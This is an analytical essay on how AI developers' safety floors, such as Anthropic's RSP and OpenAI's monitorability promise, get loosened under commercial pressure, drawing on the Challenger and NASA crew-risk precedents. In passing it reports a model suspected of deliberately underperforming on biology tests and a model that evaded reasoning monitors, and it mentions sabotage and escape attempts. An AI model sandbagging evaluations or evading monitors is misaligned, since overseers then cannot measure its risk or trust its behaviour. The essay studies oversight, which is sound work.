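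David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, rejects the argument from rivals. In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down without anyone's permission. He added that they have selfish reasons to slow down, since they would be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers want predictable models. In the two-developer example, these reasons could reduce the gain from releasing to less than 3. If it is below 2, even a selfish developer does better by blocking.

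Sacks is right that the leaders have some room, though limited. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei puts the usual gap between the top American companies at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months. A developer with a three-month lead would still be ahead after waiting six weeks for a passing model, but not after waiting a year. Competition is therefore a weak reason to avoid a short block, but it becomes a stronger reason as the block gets longer.

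### Rules that would bind everyone

A law could change the incentives directly. In the two-developer example, a penalty of more than 1 for releasing a failing model makes blocking the better choice for a developer that counts the harm to itself. For one that ignores the harm, the penalty has to exceed 3. The law works only if the authorities can detect violations and enforce the penalty against the rival.

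Many people in the industry want governments to prepare for something like this. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They said the world lacked the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace automated AI development, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately.

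Amodei went further in two essays. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access so that others could verify its promises. He wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. He also wanted governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states.

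Amodei's November essay outlined a law that would require companies to assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it, began using it internally and released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds; Amodei proposed no values for them. He argued that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public.

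Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules that suit them and hurt their competitors. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios column, quotes his argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs but the plan doesn't work for the many small custom models businesses use. Amodei answers that the law would apply only to frontier companies. That addresses much of the objection about costs, but the law wouldn't cover a smaller company that releases a dangerous model. His answer also doesn't settle who would influence the regulators, and the largest companies have the most money for lobbying.

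Some critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, comes closest of the bills to creating a power to block a release. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. Candidate B's extra percentage point of harmful compliance would not meet that standard. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of shutting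 them down.

The FRONTIER Act also has a provision that is closer to a safety floor. Licensed outside organisations would judge whether a very large developer's own safety framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* reports that the provision applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The newsletter supports national rules but warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could keep new companies out of the market. The bill would have a government watchdog check for this every year.

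None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. President Trump had dismissed the September calls for a slowdown, though The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and public concern have made safety legislation more likely. An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and Sacks considers China very unlikely to join a global agreement. Amodei wants to pair domestic rules with export controls on advanced chips, which would protect the American lead and let US companies wait longer.

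If no company could meet a binding floor, developers could no longer point to careless domestic rivals. They would all have the same reason to ask the regulator for a lower floor or more time, as most of the large American carmakers did in 1972.

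## How floors that cannot be met get loosened

The carmakers had to ask the government for more time, and in 1972 it refused. A developer that sets its own safety floors can loosen them without outside permission. Suppose it would take twelve weeks of retraining to bring candidate B's harmful compliance down from 3% to 2%, and the release is worth $10 million a week. Meeting the floor would then cost $120 million in lost revenue, plus the engineering, while raising the cap to 3% would take only a few meetings.

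This matters even if everyone is honest, because most floors have some real fault and people with $120 million at stake are more likely to find it. The result can be *quiet loosening*, in which a developer makes a floor easier to pass by changing its level, meaning or test, without announcing the change as a reduction. When a developer adjusts a floor openly, as OpenAI's framework allows if a rival drops its safeguards, outsiders at least know that the standard has fallen.

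### Lower levels and narrower definitions

Anthropic's first RSP required its tests for dangerous capabilities to give warning early enough to leave a safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish this margin. It replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates because it thought the science of testing was too immature for a precise number.

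The missing margin was one of four shortfalls that Anthropic reported from the policy's first year. Anthropic had also finished a round of tests late, used different autonomy tests from those the policy named, and left basic techniques out of some tests. It changed or clarified the rule in every case except the missing techniques, where it began to track the gaps instead. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk and concluded, among other lessons, that its policies needed more flexibility. Each change may have been right, and few companies publish such a list. But when a company rewrites the rule after most of its misses, outsiders can't easily tell whether the rule was flawed or the company just found it inconvenient.

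A developer can also keep the same limit but count fewer kinds of harmful answers towards it. If 10 of B's 30 harmful answers were in fictional stories, not counting those would cut B's rate to 2%, and B would pass.

In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, settling on a narrower reading. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research, but only offset a slowdown that would otherwise have halved it. Under the revised text, the model hasn't crossed the threshold, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is coherent, since it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and the existing trend might simply continue in this case. But the same threshold determines when Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, so the narrower reading can also delay that review.

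Revisions can also make a threshold stricter. According to thezvi, Anthropic's February threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered only damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The July text lowers this to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

### The security change before Claude Opus 4

The best-known case of a narrowed floor came in May 2025. On May 14, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its RSP. Opus 4 was the first model for which it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. The security standard had previously made an exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. On its public updates page, Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote.

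Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log. The danger from chemical and biological weapons at this level came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. The other threat that ASL-3 covered, a model sabotaging work inside the company, generally didn't depend on theft.

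This is the right sort of argument for changing a floor because it concerns the harm rather than the difficulty of compliance. But if a single employee stole the weights and published them, everyone would have access to a copy without safeguards. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, but it couldn't recall the published weights. The case for the change therefore depends on such a theft being very unlikely.

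Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticised the change the day after the release. He objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered the requirement at the last minute and then announced that it had been met. He also doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic counted an insider as sophisticated if they had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights, and he thought this might include a large share of its technical staff. If so, the company would be more exposed to outside criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. Staff would also find it harder to judge the company's security, since they can easily check it by asking whether they could steal the weights themselves.

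In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky says Anthropic's staff disagreed about which insiders the ASL-3 security standard covered. The stricter reading required the company to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access to the weights. The easier reading excluded those employees, and he thought Anthropic probably met it even without its main new measure, a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. Version 2.2 of the policy formally adopted the easier reading. Anthropic's published argument for this concerned only the threat, but by Karnofsky's account the stricter reading was also unrealistic. That doesn't prove why Anthropic chose the easier one.

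Version 2.1, issued seven weeks before the release, had removed another obstacle. Anthropic had promised to define its tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it had to define the ASL-4 tests by the time it had an ASL-3 model. It replaced that promise with one to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic listed both changes in the policy's change log but mentioned only the new promise on its updates page.

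### Choosing the test

A developer can keep the cap and the definition but pick a test that its model passes. Suppose there are five reasonable tests of harmful compliance, and B has a 20% chance of passing each, independently of the others. If the developer runs all five and reports the best result, B's chance of passing is about 67%, compared with 20% if the developer names one test beforehand.

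A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities is convenient for the developer, and a half-hearted test makes a low score more likely. In 2024, some of Anthropic's tests left out techniques that can raise a model's score considerably, such as asking it to reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models.

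Developers do need to replace tests, often because the old ones have become too easy. OpenAI built its current safety tests from difficult real conversations after its models began to score near the top on the older ones. It warns that scores in different system cards are generally not comparable. A floor of 0.9 may therefore be far stricter or looser on the new test than on the old one. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in September 2026, it also published GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. A developer that runs the old model on the new test can show whether a better score comes from the model or the test.

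Even careful tests can disagree. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own high-level biology tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some tests and deliberately underperformed. If that happens, a developer can get a reassuring result even if nobody chose an easy test.

### Judging a capability just below the trigger

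Many floors apply only once a model is dangerous enough. A developer can then avoid the floor by concluding that the model is not yet that dangerous, and the more burdensome the floor is, the more tempting that conclusion becomes.

Suppose the staff put the probability that a model has crossed a threshold at p. Declaring that it has crossed costs the company C. Failing to declare costs it L if the model really has crossed. A company that minimises its expected cost declares only if pL > C, that is, if

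p > C/L.

If L is $10 billion and C is $500 million, the company declares once it thinks the probability is above 5%. If declaring means a long pause that raises C to $8 billion, the company waits until it thinks the probability is above 80%. Attaching a severe consequence to declaring can therefore reverse the burden of proof, even if the policy formally requires the company to show that a model is safe.

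Karnofsky describes this from inside Anthropic. Under the old RSP, declaring that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down alone, which would have harmed it greatly. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he wished it weren't in that position.

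His account supports the policy he was introducing, but it is more credible because it also reflects badly on his employer's past assessments. Outsiders can't check whether the judgments were reasonable. Anthropic itself had acknowledged the problem two weeks earlier, in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a lower threshold, the ability to automate entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, similar to the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required, so less depended on the borderline judgment.

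Companies do sometimes choose the more burdensome option. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out the risk, not because it had shown the model to be dangerous. In November 2026, OpenAI declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level, and thezvi praised it for admitting this. But in both cases the company could release the model with safeguards it already had or could add, so C was fairly small. These decisions are therefore weak evidence of what either company would do if declaring that a model had reached a threshold meant not releasing it.

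Some critics think the admission of pressure counts against the whole approach. thezvi relays an argument by the commenter aysja that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure capabilities accurately when a pause is at stake, its experiment in governing itself has failed. That is a good reason for someone else to do the measuring, but it doesn't show that the company should have kept measuring under the old pressure.

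### OpenAI's unstated limit on monitoring

A developer doesn't need to loosen a floor if it has never stated the floor's level. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI promised not to let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that a model's good behaviour in training carries over to new situations (alignment generalisation).

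OpenAI gave no number, test or date for the limit, and it may go past the limit if it finds another way to show that its models behave well. That exception could be sensible, since monitoring is one of several ways to prevent harm. But OpenAI would also decide whether the new evidence was good enough.

Some OpenAI staff wanted something firmer. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness for AI self-improvement there, wrote that agreeing on shared bounds for monitorability was in everyone's interest, to avoid a race to the bottom. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published an essay the day before the wider rollout began. According to The Stack, he said he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

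OpenAI doesn't appear to have said since then where the limit lies. In November, it reported in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that in some tests the model evaded monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did. thezvi, who quotes the card, adds that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but sees no sign of a plan to reverse the trend.

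So monitoring got weaker in at least some respects within about ten weeks of the promise, and OpenAI released the model. OpenAI may have stayed within its limit, but nobody outside the company can tell, so nobody can fairly accuse it of breaking its promise. A usable limit would specify a fixed set of tests, the share of misbehaviour a monitor must catch in them, and what OpenAI will do if a model falls short.

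### The Space Shuttle's booster seals

AI companies have had published safety policies for only about three years, too short a time to see an exception become routine. The Space Shuttle provides a longer record. Its two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The rings weren't supposed to erode at all, but engineers found erosion after the second flight, in 1981. A year later, NASA concluded that it couldn't count on the backup ring in each joint, so the failure of one ring could destroy the Shuttle. NASA's rules required a working backup, but it waived that requirement in March 1983.

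After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that gas had burned through the main ring in one joint and eroded the backup. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, issued a launch constraint, a formal notice of a safety problem serious enough to stop a launch. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The seventh flight, Challenger, also launched despite the constraint, on January 28, 1986. A booster joint failed in the cold weather, and all seven people aboard died.

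The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, reported in June 1986 that the senior managers responsible for the launch had not known about the constraint or the six waivers. It found that NASA had no system that forced all levels of management to consider such waivers. Five days before the launch, an entry in Marshall's tracking system listed the erosion problem as closed, although nobody had fixed the joint.

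Each successful flight made the next waiver look safer than it was. If the joint had a 4% chance of causing a disaster on each flight, six flights in a row would still succeed about 78% of the time. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, criticised treating past success as evidence of safety in an appendix to its report. NASA had described erosion through a third of a ring's radius as a safety factor of three, though the design called for no erosion. Feynman also wrote that officials subtly altered the criteria, often with apparently logical arguments, so that flights could still be certified in time.

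After years of studying the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the rules themselves allowed waivers, through a procedure with its own paperwork and engineering analysis. She had expected to find managers who broke rules to keep to the schedule. Engineers saw something the design didn't allow, studied it, and decided that the risk was acceptable. The next, slightly worse result was then a small step from what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*. Pressure to keep flying shaped what seemed reasonable to people who believed they were being careful.

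Vaughan's account shows that honest staff and good records may not prevent loosening. NASA recorded every waiver, but the sixth was no harder to get than the first, and the people who could have objected to the series of waivers didn't know about it.

### One in 270

NASA handled a later safety floor more openly. When it hired Boeing and SpaceX to fly astronauts to the International Space Station, it required that the chance of death or permanent disability among the crew be at most 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission. The Shuttle's risk in its last years was about 1 in 90. Both companies struggled to meet the requirement, largely because tiny meteoroids and debris could damage a capsule during its months in orbit. In 2017, a member of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel called the estimated risk to crews the programme's top safety concern.

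The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2018 that NASA could still certify a capsule that missed the requirement by relying on operational measures, though this might mean accepting a higher or less certain risk. One such measure was to inspect the capsule for damage before the crew flew home. The GAO also found that NASA lacked a consistent way to judge the risk. It recommended that the officials involved agree before the certification review how to decide what risk was tolerable. In May 2020, shortly before SpaceX's first flight with astronauts, NASA estimated the risk for that flight at 1 in 276.

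NASA's estimate of 1 in 276 narrowly meets the limit of 1 in 270, and it comes from a model because no realistic number of flights could confirm it. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 270 would take about 800 flights without a loss. The difference between 270 and 276 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. An acceptable estimate also doesn't mean that a vehicle will work. NASA cleared Boeing's Starliner for a crewed test in 2024, but brought the capsule home empty after it had thruster failures and helium leaks on the way to the station.

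Still, the requirement did some good even while the companies were missing it. The number stayed at 270, outside bodies discussed the shortfall in public for years before anyone flew, and NASA had to look for ways to make up the difference. By contrast, the people deciding on the launch in the booster seal case hadn't heard of the constraint.

### Making changes costly

One remedy for quiet loosening is to keep the floors strict and make them hard to change or waive. The simplest step is a public change log. Anthropic promises to publish every new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. Without that record, Greenblatt would have found it harder to show what version 2.2 changed.

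Publication can also discourage changes before anyone formally proposes them. Anthropic published a report on how it met ASL-3. Karnofsky recalls that when staff later discussed altering the company's classifiers or exempting a customer from them, people often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in the next update.

California has required something similar since January 2026. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, about 17 hours of revenue for the developer in the example.

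The duty is useful but weak, because nobody has to approve the justification and a developer can change a floor, launch, and explain the change afterwards. If Anthropic had made its May 2025 change under this deadline, it could have given its reasons as late as 22 days after the release. Anthropic also keeps the RSP separate from the documents it uses to comply with laws such as SB 53, so the legal duty to justify changes may not extend to the RSP.

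A law that holds companies to their published promises also gives them a reason to promise less. thezvi wonders whether Anthropic describes the targets in its roadmap as goals rather than commitments to avoid violating SB 53 or New York's similar RAISE Act. There is no direct evidence of this, but a company's lawyers would have good reason to suggest that wording.

A stronger step is to give the decision to people who aren't responsible for the launch. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and also decide on risk reports and the releases that depend on them. The board must approve policy changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its approval is a real check, but the board is also responsible for the company's finances.

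The board that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Columbia in 2003 recommended that NASA set up an independent engineering authority with sole power to grant waivers of technical standards and no responsibility for cost or schedule. It also found that the Shuttle programme had more than 3,000 waivers for components whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and that over a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

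Waivers that expire would address that. In the example, the developer could release B with a 90-day waiver of the harm cap. When the waiver expires, the developer must replace B with a model that passes, withdraw it, or persuade a more senior and more independent group to grant another waiver. Anyone asking for a renewal should have to list every earlier waiver. A third request to waive the same floor would be good evidence that the developer has changed its standard, and the developer should then have to say so.

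Strict procedures for changing floors protect bad floors as well as good ones. Karnofsky needed about a year to replace a policy he thought was distorting the company's work. The procedures also cover only the written text. If changing it takes a year and a public explanation, staff who want to launch have more reason to use an easier test or to judge that a capability falls just short of the trigger, and neither appears in a change log.

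### Making failure cheaper to admit

The other remedy lowers the penalty for bad news, so that people have less reason to avoid it. Karnofsky argues that it is easier to be honest in Anthropic's new risk reports because they only have to describe the risk, and a bad finding no longer automatically triggers a pause. He thinks embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews will still motivate staff to meet their goals. thezvi, who dislikes the new policy, agrees that reports are more likely to be honest and complete if they can't block anything, but considers the lack of a barrier to release the policy's most important flaw.

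Which effect is larger depends on how much strict consequences discourage staff from admitting that a model is dangerous. Suppose strict consequences would prevent 90% of the harm in the cases staff admit, but staff would admit only 20% of real cases. Overall, that would prevent 18% of the harm. If milder consequences led staff to admit 80% of real cases but prevented only 40% of the harm in each, they would prevent 32% overall. In this example, strict consequences do more good if staff still admit at least 36% of real cases, and at 60% they would prevent 54% of the harm. Nobody knows the true share for any AI company, and Karnofsky's testimony suggests only that the pressure was considerable.

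Aviation encourages pilots to report mistakes without loosening its safety requirements for aircraft. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. But a plane that isn't fit to fly stays on the ground even if its crew reported the problem.

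An AI developer could similarly protect the people who report a failed floor while still holding back the model. It would help to pay the safety team the same whether or not the model ships, and to have borderline cases judged by outsiders, who don't lose $120 million if the model fails. The company would still have its own interest in the result, and could limit what the assessors see or hire more lenient ones next time.

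### Who could check Anthropic's aim

Anthropic has promised to "strive to avoid" weakening its roadmap goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This is the right aim, but it is hard to verify, because a company that gives up on a goal can nearly always find another reason for doing so. It might honestly decide, but only after failing, that the goal was less useful than it had thought.

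Several groups could review such a change. Anthropic's risk reports must discuss changes to the roadmap and any missed goals. At least 200 employees see the unredacted reports, though before July 2026 all staff with regular clearance did. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, but it would be hard to prove that the company had failed to *strive*. The third party that reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

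Outside reviewers of the risk reports can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve their selection. They may publish their disagreements, and since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review at any time. But the reviewers can't block a release or a change of goals, and a review is mandatory only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the AI research threshold.

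Their task would be easier if Anthropic wrote down, when it set a goal, which findings would justify dropping it. Some goals already have a usable test. For example, according to thezvi, Anthropic aims to have world-class internal red-teaming by January 1, 2027. In the RSP, it defines success as being better at finding potential jailbreaks than all participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Anthropic has the records to make that comparison, and outsiders could check the answer if it let a reviewer see them.
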